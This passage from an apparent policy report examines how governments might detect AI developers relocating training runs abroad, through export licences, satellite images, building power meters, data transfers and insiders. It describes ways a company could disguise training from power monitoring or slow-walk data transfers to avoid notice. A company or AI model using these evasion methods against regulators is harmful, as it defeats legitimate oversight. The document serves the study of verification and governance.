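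Singapore claims to be better informed. Wong said that his government knew exactly how companies had deployed advanced chips in its data centres and could arrange for US officials to check them. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, had already undergone an on-site check in June 2025. The US government blacklisted several entities affiliated with Megaspeed only about 17 months later. Investigators may have had good reasons for the delay, but even the longest worthwhile training run would have finished in that time.

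### How long licences take

A licence application is the best warning in the chain because the authority learns of the plan from the applicant and can prevent it by withholding approval. China's travel approvals work the same way.

Under a 1995 executive order, US agencies have 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for further information. The data centres facing the February deadline also have 90 days, so one that took four weeks to prepare its application could not count on an answer in time.

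Political decisions can make the process much faster or slower. In mid-July 2025, Nvidia said it was applying to resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and the Commerce Department began issuing licences around 8 August, less than four weeks later. Approvals for the Gulf took longer. US law already required licences for advanced chips going to most of the Middle East, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explained in May 2025. That month, the United States and the UAE signed a framework for cooperation on AI. The main steps that followed were:

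| Date | Step | Time since the framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft received licences to send more Nvidia chips to the UAE | 4 months |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 | 6 months |
| By May 2026 | The first chips reached the Abu Dhabi campus | 12 months |
| 10 July 2026 | BIS approved licence-free shipments to the UAE government and certain companies | 14 months |

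These intervals include negotiation between governments, and the companies' application dates aren't public, so the intervals are a poor guide to how long BIS takes to process an ordinary application. They show that permission for a foreign cluster can take months even when both governments want it built.

The last step, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in its *News and Updates*, removed much of that warning. Holland & Knight report that shipments to the UAE still need a licence unless they involve only preapproved parties, so a US developer working with approved companies might no longer have to apply.

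Licence decisions may also be hard to predict because several agencies have a say. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the remote access rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

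### Bitcoin miners leaving China

Bitcoin mining in 2021 is the best-measured example of companies moving computing hardware abroad after a ban. Miners run specialised chips that make enormous numbers of guesses, and earn new bitcoins when one is right. Anyone can estimate the world's total mining power from how often correct guesses appear, so the public could see the ban's effect within days.

A committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining on 21 May 2021, and provincial governments then ordered mines to close. The world's mining power fell by about half between mid-May and early July and did not return to its earlier level until December. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, using data from groups of miners, estimated that China's share fell from 44% in May to zero in July. Between April and the end of August, the US share rose from 17% to 35%, and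 Kazakhstan's rose from 8% to 18%.

BIT Mining, a Chinese company listed in New York, was among the fastest. On 24 May it announced an investment in a 100-megawatt site in Kazakhstan. Four weeks later it delivered its first 320 machines to the country and expected to switch them on within a week. The announcement therefore came about five weeks before the first machines were due to start running, although the company's other machines took longer to move.

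The recovery is an imperfect measure of how long relocation takes, because miners elsewhere were also switching on new machines and some Chinese miners may not have moved at all. By September, the Cambridge figures again placed about a fifth of the world's mining in China, most likely because many miners had stayed and used foreign internet addresses to hide their locations. A regulator that relied on the July figure would have concluded that the ban had worked completely.

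AI clusters are harder to move than mining machines. Each mining machine works alone, so an owner can start earning with 320 of them while the rest are in transit. A large training run needs thousands of chips on the same fast network, and the newest racks need liquid cooling and far more power than a mining shed could supply. Much of the hardware also falls under export controls that did not apply to mining machines leaving China.

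Downtime is expensive too. If a developer took a week to dismantle 100,000 H100s, a week to ship them and 19 days to restart them, it would lose nearly five weeks of computing, worth about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour, before any freight or building costs. Miners accepted the interruption because their machines could no longer legally run in China. An AI developer that could rent chips abroad would probably leave its own where they were.

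### Lead times

Training could start an estimated three weeks to seven months after the chips ship. The low estimate adds a few days in transit to the 19 days xAI took from delivery to training. The high estimate is based on Stargate UAE, whose first chips had arrived by May 2026 and whose operator expected to hand over capacity before the end of the year. Where the law requires an export licence, the application could come seven weeks to more than a year before training. The seven-week figure assumes approval as quick as Nvidia's for the H20, followed by the fastest delivery and installation.

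Governments lose some of this lead time because they receive many of the records late. A three-week lead time can run out before the monthly report arrives, and usually runs out before trade statistics do. An export filing arrives before the shipment leaves, but exists only for chips shipped from the United States.

If a developer rents chips already installed in the host country, the data centre may have the developer's name in its records from the customer checks that the remote access rule now encourages. However, the chip supplier has no reason to ask for those records until the data centre orders more chips.

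## Satellite images and power measurements

A regulator can buy satellite images of a foreign building site without asking anyone, but it needs help from a company or another government to see shipping records. The images can show a large data centre under construction, often more than a year before it opens, but not what its chips are doing. Measurements of the building's electrical power can sometimes show this, but someone must first install a meter on its supply.

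### What an AI data centre looks like from above

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The first is cooling equipment, rectangular units topped with fans, which usually extends onto the roof or the ground outside because the chips give off so much heat. The second is a row of backup generators beside the building. The third is a nearby substation, which in the United States usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A similar hall with only trucks and loading bays around it is more likely to be a warehouse.

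These features appear at different stages of construction:

| Stage | What an image shows | Image needed | Estimated time before first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthworks | Cleared land | Free, low resolution | 12 to 24 months |
| Shell and roof | A large flat-roofed building | Free, low resolution | 5 to 18 months |
| Cooling and generators | Fan units, rows of generators | 50 cm per pixel; finer to count small fans | 3 to 15 months |
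| Operation | Turning fans, water vapour, parked cars | High resolution | None |

Substations can appear at different points in this order, because a developer in a hurry may start with its own power plant and connect to the grid later.

The estimates draw partly on Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has an unusually detailed public timeline. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and lists the first building as operating by 11 June 2025, 20 months later. The evidence was a coloured blur on some of the building's cooling fans. Satellites often record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan leaves coloured traces. In March 2026, water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that the building was still in use.

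Two of the Horinger buildings show how uncertain the later stages are. On 24 February 2025, Building 1 was structurally complete and Building 4 lacked only several cooling towers. Building 1 was running 107 days later, but Building 4 took almost 15 months. An analyst who saw both in February would have had little reason to expect Building 4 to take four times as long.

The earliest stage gives the longest notice but the least evidence of what the building is for. Workers cleared land for three zones at Horinger at the same time, and in October 2023 all three were bare earth. Two of them later received enough cooling for AI chips, and the third did not.

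Some other sites have been faster and others slower. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the gigawatt-scale sites in Epoch AI's survey, while xAI took 122 days in Memphis.

### From fans to chips

Once the cooling equipment is in place, an analyst can estimate how many chips the building can hold. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat each type of unit removes, given the number and size of its fans. It multiplies this figure by the number of units, corrects for heat from sources other than the computers, and divides the result by the power each chip needs.

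Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google building in Omaha, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. An early estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was an impossible 1.5 gigawatts, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI now expects its estimates of how much power a site's computers need to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. If it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure will usually be between 71 and 140, which is accurate enough for a regulator to judge whether a frontier training run would fit.

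Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking it because it is so hard to determine from them the number and type of chips and how much power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that no satellite can see a chip, but thinks images are still good enough for broad estimates of capacity and for checking what companies say about their progress. Checking companies' claims is probably the more valuable use for early warning, because a regulator that already knows about a foreign project mostly needs to know whether it is ahead of schedule.

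Images are also fairly cheap. Commercial providers charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $300, a weekly image of a two-square-kilometre campus would cost about $31,000 a year. Public analysts buy far fewer images than this. Epoch AI's page on Horinger lists seven high-resolution images, and its page on a larger campus in Malaysia lists two. Most of the detection delay in the public record comes from how rarely anyone looks, and a regulator could easily look more often at a site it knew about.

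### How much the public survey covers

Finding an unknown site is much harder. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used Epoch AI's data to examine whether inspectors enforcing an international AI agreement could find every large cluster. Epoch AI had by then located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that owned them.

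Epoch AI estimates that its survey covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. That figure is already out of date, and by late November the survey included 96 sites, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. Most of these sites are in the United States, so coverage is thinnest abroad, where a US regulator would look for a relocated training run. Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States to compensate.

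Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI had not traced to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The rest belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, because a million H100s in one place would need well over a gigawatt, and a run like Grok 4's could be finished in nine months with 54,000, only about 5% as many.

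Even a complete register of owners would not name the developers that rent the chips.

Epoch AI usually learns about a site from news stories, company announcements or social media before checking satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site in Indiana. They would not have known which county to search if nobody had written about the project.

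### How small a site can be and still stand out

The usual lower limit for spotting a data centre from orbit is about 10 megawatts. This figure comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). They don't give the sample size, so the perfect score above 10 megawatts could rest on a handful of sites. They also don't say how often the program mistook ordinary buildings for data centres, which would matter a great deal when searching a whole country.

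Cooling equipment is an independent reason to expect a limit around there. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI data centre fits on about 2,000 square metres, and a cluster of towers looks odd beside a building that small, since only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A one-megawatt data centre needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 0.1-megawatt one fits in a 12-metre container.

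Koopmanschap and Barten convert the 10-megawatt detection limit to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents and warn that the limit rests on a single analysis. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to find them. The limit also applies only if nobody is trying to hide a site. If somebody is, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

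Some AI data centres have no obvious fans outside, even when nobody is trying to conceal them. Amazon's standard design is one example, and it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

At 40% utilisation, a 10,000-chip site could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in nine months, more than four times GPT-4's training compute and about a fifth of Grok 4's. A site for a run the size of Grok 4's, at about 92 megawatts, would be well above Clymer's limit. But his program only labels images that somebody has already selected. Epoch AI says its search may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, so an analyst might never find a frontier-sized site that would be easy to recognise in an image.

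### When only the tenant changes

DayOne Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, is the fifth-largest known AI data centre by power capacity. According to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, land clearing began in June 2023, and the first two buildings in the part of the site that Epoch AI tracks were fully operating by the end of 2024. By October 2026 the site held an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents, more than ten times what a training run like Grok 4's would need. The last four buildings account for about half of that. Epoch AI judged from their condition in April that they would take three months to finish and another three to reach full capacity.

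Nusajaya is about as visible as a foreign data centre can be, yet Epoch AI lists the owner of its chips as unknown, and outsiders can't tell who rents them either. If a developer took over one tenant's halls, the cooling fans would keep running, so their activity wouldn't reveal the change.

SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. It says the image reveals near-real-time activity inside the data centre, including at the cooling systems and substations. If that is right, a regulator could use such images to tell when a new hall starts work. But the regulator could not tell from them that a training run had begun, because all busy chips give off heat, including those mining bitcoin.

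### Why training has a rhythm

In each step of a training run, every chip computes on its own share of the data, then the chips exchange results before any of them can begin the next step. Computing takes more power than exchanging, so the whole cluster's demand rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model, adapted from earlier work on the electricity grid, in which the chips' demand drops by about 30% during the exchange. On a 92-megawatt cluster, that would be a swing of around 20 megawatts, after allowing for equipment that draws constant power.

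Power use during inference can vary as much as during training, or more, but it lacks training's regular pattern. Users' requests arrive at different times, and the software changes the group of requests it is working on at every step.

The rhythm of a site's power use is important because the size of the load is weak evidence of what the site does. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. A utility's billing records could help a regulator find a large building it had missed in satellite images, but they wouldn't show what the building is used for. A site with its own power plant might not appear in those records.

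### Measurements on real chips

Two studies from 2026, which Kimpson and colleagues cite, identified training from measurements of real hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a fast current probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used counters built into the chip, which record its power, memory use and activity once a second, and reached 98.2%.

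Disguising workloads weakened both methods. Gargiulo and Kulp's method still worked against many attempts at disguise but not all, and the attempts they measured on an Nvidia H200 reduced the operator's training speed by 28% to 69%. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's method fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

A regulator would struggle to use either method at a foreign site. The operator owns the counters and could falsify their readings, and a probe on the supply cables requires access to the inside of the servers. A meter on the main supply to a rack or building is much easier to install and protect, but it measures the combined power of thousands of chips and takes readings about a million times less often than the probe.

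### A simulated meter on the whole building

Kimpson and colleagues studied whether such a meter would be enough, using simulated data because measurements from real facilities are proprietary. In each test, a site was supposed to be answering users' requests, and a program had to decide from five minutes of readings whether the site was training a model instead.

The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating processor or a congested network slows the whole run. A conventional test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs with no drift, but only 23% when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar that follows a tone as it changes pitch. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames, measures how strong each frequency is in each frame, and looks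 for the best path from frame to frame:

V = (1/N) × max [ΣL − λΣ|Δk|]

N is the number of frames. L is the logarithm of the power at the chosen frequency, relative to the median for that frame. Δk is the number of frequency bands the path moves between consecutive frames, and λ is the penalty per band, set at 1. A training run scores highly because its strong frequency persists, even if it drifts. Inference also produces strong frequencies, but they come and go, so a path that linked them would lose most of its score to penalties.

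At a false-alarm rate of 1% for five-minute recordings, the method detected 96% to 100% of undisguised runs, depending on the drift. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An ordinary electricity meter that records consumption every 15 or 30 minutes would be useless for this.

A 1% false alarm rate is also too high for continuous monitoring, since an innocent site would trigger about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from many recordings and set the threshold so that about one innocent site in a thousand would trigger a false alarm. They also tested several kinds of disguise. The most effective hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but the combined test caught 44% of runs disguised this way within an hour and 87% within a day. In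 a real but very small training experiment, the disguises that worked best required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. A developer that had gone abroad to save time would be reluctant to accept that, though nobody has checked whether the increase would be similar at frontier scale.

These measured and simulated results are promising, but they don't prove that the system works. The simulated training follows published measurements of real clusters. Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulated inference themselves and haven't compared it with real readings, so the false alarm rate at an actual data centre could be quite different. Large batches of inference and a chip's own power controls can also run in regular cycles. Equipment that steadies a site's demand on the grid might remove much of the signal. A trial with many real chips and an external meter would settle several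 of these points. Kimpson and colleagues plan one but don't yet have the hardware.

### What a meter adds to warning time

Even a perfect meter would give no lead time, because the rhythm starts with the first training step. If the meter took one day to identify a run and the regulator needed 30 days to issue an order, the usable warning would be 0 − 1 − 30 = −31 days, meaning the order would arrive 31 days into the run. The meter would still be useful for long runs, since a 145-day run would have 79% of its computation left at that point, and the 96-day final stage described earlier would have 68% left. The short tests that engineers run beforehand should produce the same rhythm, and might give a few days' notice if the regulator took them seriously.

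The meter also has to be installed before the training run starts. A satellite image taken a year earlier could help most here, because it would give the regulator time to negotiate access with the host country or the operator. If the data centre already exists, the regulator would have to choose the site without that warning.

A power meter would be least informative at a site where training is routine. Its readings can't identify the tenant, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that at a site with permission for some training, the rhythm of the power draw alone would not show which run produced it or how large that run was. If Nusajaya's tenants already train models there, a relocated run could begin in one of its halls and look much like the earlier work.

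## Data transfers and reports from insiders

A power meter can show that a foreign cluster is training a model, but not whose model it is. The developer's records can show whose it is, because somebody has to transfer the training data and code to the cluster. The people who plan the move know even more, and earlier. But hardly anyone with this information has a duty to give it to a regulator.

### What has to cross the border

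A developer that starts a training run from scratch abroad needs to send only data and code. If it plans to do just the final stage there, it must also send the existing weights. If it moves a run already under way, it must also send the optimiser state, a set of running averages that the training program keeps for each weight. With common settings, the weights and optimiser state together take about 14 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for the weights alone.

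The transfer time in seconds is the size in bytes times eight, divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. The engineers who carried drives to Malaysia had 80 terabytes, or 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, which would take 64,000 seconds (about 18 hours) to send at 10 gigabits a second. Real connections are somewhat slower than the full speed assumed here.

| What moves | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits | At 100 gigabits |
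|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code (assumed size) | 10 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 8 seconds | under a second |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | under 3 minutes |
| The same weights with optimiser state | 14 terabytes | 31 hours | 3 hours | 19 minutes |
| Training data, as in Malaysia | 80 terabytes | 7.4 days | 18 hours | under 2 hours |
| A large collection of images and video (assumed size) | 1 petabyte | 93 days | 9 days | 22 hours |

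Eighty terabytes of text is roughly 20 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), at about four bytes per token. That is a plausible amount of training data for a large language model.

A developer in no hurry could make the transfer very hard to notice. Sending 80 terabytes over 60 days takes only about 123 megabits a second, as much as 25 people streaming high-definition films. Training can start before the copying finishes. A 145-day run that reads its data once uses about 0.55 terabytes a day, which a 51-megabit-a-second connection could deliver during the run. The developer could also download public web pages again in the host country and send only code.

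Data transfer is therefore a late sign, with an estimated lead time of zero to two weeks. The upper end allows a week to copy 80 terabytes at 1 gigabit per second and several days for tests. A petabyte would take much longer at that speed, but the developer would have a strong reason to rent a faster connection, because 2,400 idle chips cost about $115,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour. It could also copy the data to foreign storage months earlier, but the transfer would then look like a backup.

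### Who would see the transfer

A network operator can see the addresses at each end of a transfer, its timing and its volume, but encryption hides the contents. The volume doesn't stand out, because a transfer at 10 gigabits a second uses 0.005% of the capacity of an undersea cable that can carry 200 terabits a second.

A cloud company that stores the data can see which account copied it and to which region. It also charges for the copying, but the charge is a trivial part of a large developer's bill. At a typical list price of 2 cents a gigabyte, moving 80 terabytes between regions costs $1,600.

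The developer's own security team has the best view of data transfers because it can usually identify the files, the employee who sent them and the manager who approved the transfer.

Most large transfers abroad are routine. When a company releases a model, it copies the weights to every site that will serve users, so sending 2 terabytes to a foreign data centre is normal. Transfers of training data or optimiser state are stronger evidence of training abroad, because a site that only answers users' requests needs neither. But only someone who can identify the files can tell them from weights, and companies also keep backups of training data abroad.

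None of these observers has a general duty to report a transfer to a regulator. US law generally bars communications and cloud companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government, so a regulator would need a legal order and would have to know which company to ask about. A provider in the host country is no more likely to report a transfer, and a US developer would pass the customer checks that WilmerHale describes under the remote access rule.

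The Chinese government gets advance notice of some data exports. Companies must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" or personal data on a large number of people out of the country. The assessment is supposed to take 45 working days, far longer than the transfer itself. A developer whose training data consists of public web text might not need an assessment.

### Developers' own limits on outbound traffic

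Some developers already watch for large data transfers, because a thief would have to make one to steal a model's weights. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are so large, a slow connection gives the security team more time to notice a theft. At 10 megabits a second, a 2-terabyte file would take 18.5 days to copy. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a "deny-by-default" policy, under which its systems can't connect to the internet without explicit approval.

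These measures protect a company against theft, but they don't prevent it from choosing to send the weights abroad, since the managers who want the transfer can have it approved. Each approval leaves a record, so a regulator with the right to see every exception to the limits might learn of a transfer before the copying began. No developer is known to have offered this access.

Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter arrangement, in which strong security keeps the weights inside a data centre that inspectors watch closely. They propose it mainly for monitoring models in use, but it would also prevent a developer from quietly taking a finished base model abroad for its last stage of training. They list securing weights against theft among the measures that developers have to start work on early, and think most of the methods they survey need years of research before they can be used.

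### The lost export classification for weights

For a few months in 2025, it looked as if US developers would need permission to send their best models abroad. In January, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of advanced models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), developers would have needed a licence to send any country the weights of a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have refused applications by default. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* limited the control to certain closed-weight models, meaning those whose developers don't publish the weights.

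Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 remote access rule removed 4E091, the export classification for model weights, so no licence application under it will reveal a transfer. The practical loss is small, since the Bureau of Industry and Security says the AI Diffusion Rule, which created the classification, was never enforced. The classification would have been most useful for detecting a developer that pre-trains at home and takes the weights abroad for the final stage of training. It would have been of little use against a run that starts from scratch abroad, because there are no weights to export beforehand.

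The Commerce Department can still require an individual company to get a licence for specific exports by sending it an "is informed" letter. It sent one to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the letter covered any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models, including access by foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice and disabled the models for everyone. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos requirement two weeks later and had lifted the restrictions on both models by 30 June.

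The letter responded to concerns about the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, not to concerns about moving training. It is relevant here because it took effect without advance warning, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out. A regulator that could use such a letter to stop a transfer of weights could act very quickly. The legal basis is uncertain, though. Mondaq calls it novel to treat an AI model as an item under export law, and the essay considers it unsettled whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export. Sending a copy of the weights to another country looks much more like an ordinary export. According to WilmerHale, the remote access rule also gave BIS a new power to send such letters.

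A letter sent to one company after officials become suspicious can't provide the first warning. If Commerce instead told every frontier developer in advance that it needed a licence to move weights abroad, that requirement would do much of what 4E091 was meant to do.

### Whether the law protects an employee who reports a move

A developer moving training offshore to leased chips might need to tell only a few dozen people: executives, lawyers, finance staff and the engineers who prepare the run. Any of them could report the move, but they might lose a job, a visa or valuable shares by doing so. Whistleblower law is supposed to reduce that risk.

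California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first US law on frontier AI safety. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 10,800 H100s running for nine months. A developer already above that threshold remains covered even if the run it moves abroad is small. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

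Whether SB 53 protects someone who reports a planned move depends on what is wrong with the plan. The table shows how the law would apply to four possible reports, based on the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

| What the employee reports | Likely protection |
|---|---|
| A lawful plan to train abroad | None |
| A plan that would break a law on training | Uncertain until the company breaks the law |
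| A breach of the company's published safety framework, or a materially false statement about its risks | Any employee of a large developer |
| A danger of catastrophe, with no breach of law | Only staff responsible for critical safety incidents |

To meet the standard in the last row, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An engineer who knows only that a training run is moving to Norway would be very unlikely to meet this standard.

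SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include the theft of weights that leads to injury or loss of property. A relocation doesn't count as theft, because the company authorised the copying.

For the second row, much depends on how the legislature wrote the rule the developer wants to avoid. If the rule covers only training inside the country, moving training abroad is legal and the employee has no violation to report. A regulator that wants insiders to come forward could ask for a law requiring developers to notify it before they train abroad. Employees would then be protected if they reported a developer's failure to notify, because that failure would be a violation. California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, which might help an engineer told to prepare an illegal training run.

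The protection also leaves out contractors and probably most people a foreign subsidiary hires, because it covers only employees with contracts under California law. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, although the employee can also sue for damages.

The European Union protects a wider group. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, and it extends to contractors and to relatives who might suffer retaliation. The AI Act applies to models offered in the EU wherever the developer trains them, so moving a run abroad is not a breach. But a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that such a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. An employee could report a failure to notify, which might happen before the run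 starts. The Commission could learn from a notification that a large run was coming, but not necessarily where.

The United States does not appear to have a federal whistleblower law for AI staff. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees who report AI-related dangers to national security. It would suit reports of a secret relocation much better than California's law, which has a 50-death threshold. Existing securities law protects people who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company misled investors, which could apply if a prospectus misdescribed a plan to train abroad.

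### How much insiders are likely to reveal

Other verification researchers besides Scher and Thiergart also expect a lot from insiders. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which five include whistleblower protections, four include interviews or human intelligence, and two would monitor where AI researchers work. Most of these proposals aim to find hidden chips, which is easier than learning about a training run that hasn't started.

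Nobody has publicly tested how soon AI employees would report a plan to move training offshore. Precedents from other fields suggest that insiders can reveal a lot, but may do so late. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a newspaper photographs of its interior in 1986, about two decades after Israel is thought to have built its first nuclear weapon.

The Chinese cases are probably better evidence. Insiders' accounts of the Malaysian leases reached the press months late, but CNBC's sources described Moonshot's search for European chips before anyone had reported a completed deal. Renewing an existing lease would involve far fewer people than a search for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

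Interviews have an advantage over waiting for employees to come forward, because an employee can stay silent at no personal risk, but lying to a federal investigator is a crime. A regulator with the power to question staff could regularly ask the engineers who schedule large runs whether they are preparing one for a foreign site. The company could respond by telling fewer engineers where the run will take place.

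An insider could give an estimated two weeks to five months of warning before a training run on leased chips. The five-month figure is based on the earliest plausible date for the request to set up the Kuala Lumpur company. The two-week figure assumes that the first person willing to talk learns of the plan only when the data is ready to move. If the developer has to wait for new capacity, the warning could exceed a year. These estimates assume that somebody reports the plan as soon as they learn of it, which few people would do.

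The reporting channels can use up much of that time. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. An engineer who learned of the plan eight weeks before the run and waited for the first update would have lost more than half of those weeks. The California attorney general's hotline forwards calls to whichever agency seems appropriate, and that agency may not understand them. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites a survey of employees at frontier developers in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

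## Can preparation be told apart from ordinary expansion?

Nearly every sign described so far would also appear if a developer were simply growing. This overlap would matter less if, as Redwood Research argued about US frontier companies in its 2026 essay, leaving the country were too conspicuous for any government to miss.

### Whether a frontier company could leave unnoticed

The essay is about a company that wants to escape the US government's power altogether. Renting from American cloud providers would leave it within that power, so it would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, but a frontier company would have to move millions, from data centres that officials could easily watch. Any bank, shipper or cloud company that helped would risk legal trouble.

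Redwood Research doesn't think the company could leave its assets behind either. The company would struggle to replace its chips, because the US could threaten manufacturers' access to American equipment and software. It would lose its American investors and every international bank that wants to do business in the US. It would lose its lead without its intellectual property. If it took the intellectual property secretly, it might give itself away by producing a very capable model without a long training run.

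Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that the US government was allowing chip sales to China and that companies were already building data centres in the Middle East. The author accepted this as weak evidence that officials might be more permissive than the essay assumed, but thought the cases were different. Chip exports earn money for American companies and the government can stop them later, whereas it can't easily bring back a company that has left.

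Another reader doubted that moving intellectual property would be illegal, because no export restriction seemed to cover model weights. This objection has looked stronger since BIS removed its classification for weights in November 2026, although the Commerce Department can still require an individual company to get a licence.

The most important objection for early warning came from a reader who argued that, over two years or more, the location of a company's existing chips hardly matters compared with where it installs new ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. If a developer grew that quickly and put all the growth abroad, three quarters of its computing power would be outside the US after a year. No existing chips would have left the country, and the shift would have no specific date.

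In a brief discussion, Redwood Research predicts "substantial backlash from the government" even if a company moves its employees and data centres gradually, and says the company would still find it very difficult to disentangle itself from American banks and cloud providers. It cites a Biden-era rule that required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the US as evidence that the government would discourage a gradual move. But the Trump administration rescinded that rule, so it is weak evidence of what officials would do now. The discussion is also about whether the government would object to a gradual move, while a regulator needs to know when the government would notice one.

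The essay's main claims have very different amounts of support:

| Claim | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Moving controlled chips out of the US counts as an export | Existing export rules | Established |
| Frontier companies depend on chips in the US | Anthropic told investors that most of its data centres are there; the essay's author found no good figures for every company | Probably true for now |
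| People would notice a whole company leaving | Manus made the news by moving about 40 engineers, but only after they had gone | Well supported, though the news may come late |
| The government would act against a frontier developer | The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 | Some support |
| The government would stop a gradual shift | A rescinded rule and, since November, a threatened tax | Prediction |

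The government has shown that it can act abruptly. Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*, reports that after sudden export-control moves against Anthropic and OpenAI, Microsoft's president complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules. But the Anthropic letter restricted access to finished models, so it doesn't show how officials would respond to a company that was training more of its models abroad each year.

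### US moratoriums and the search for foreign sites

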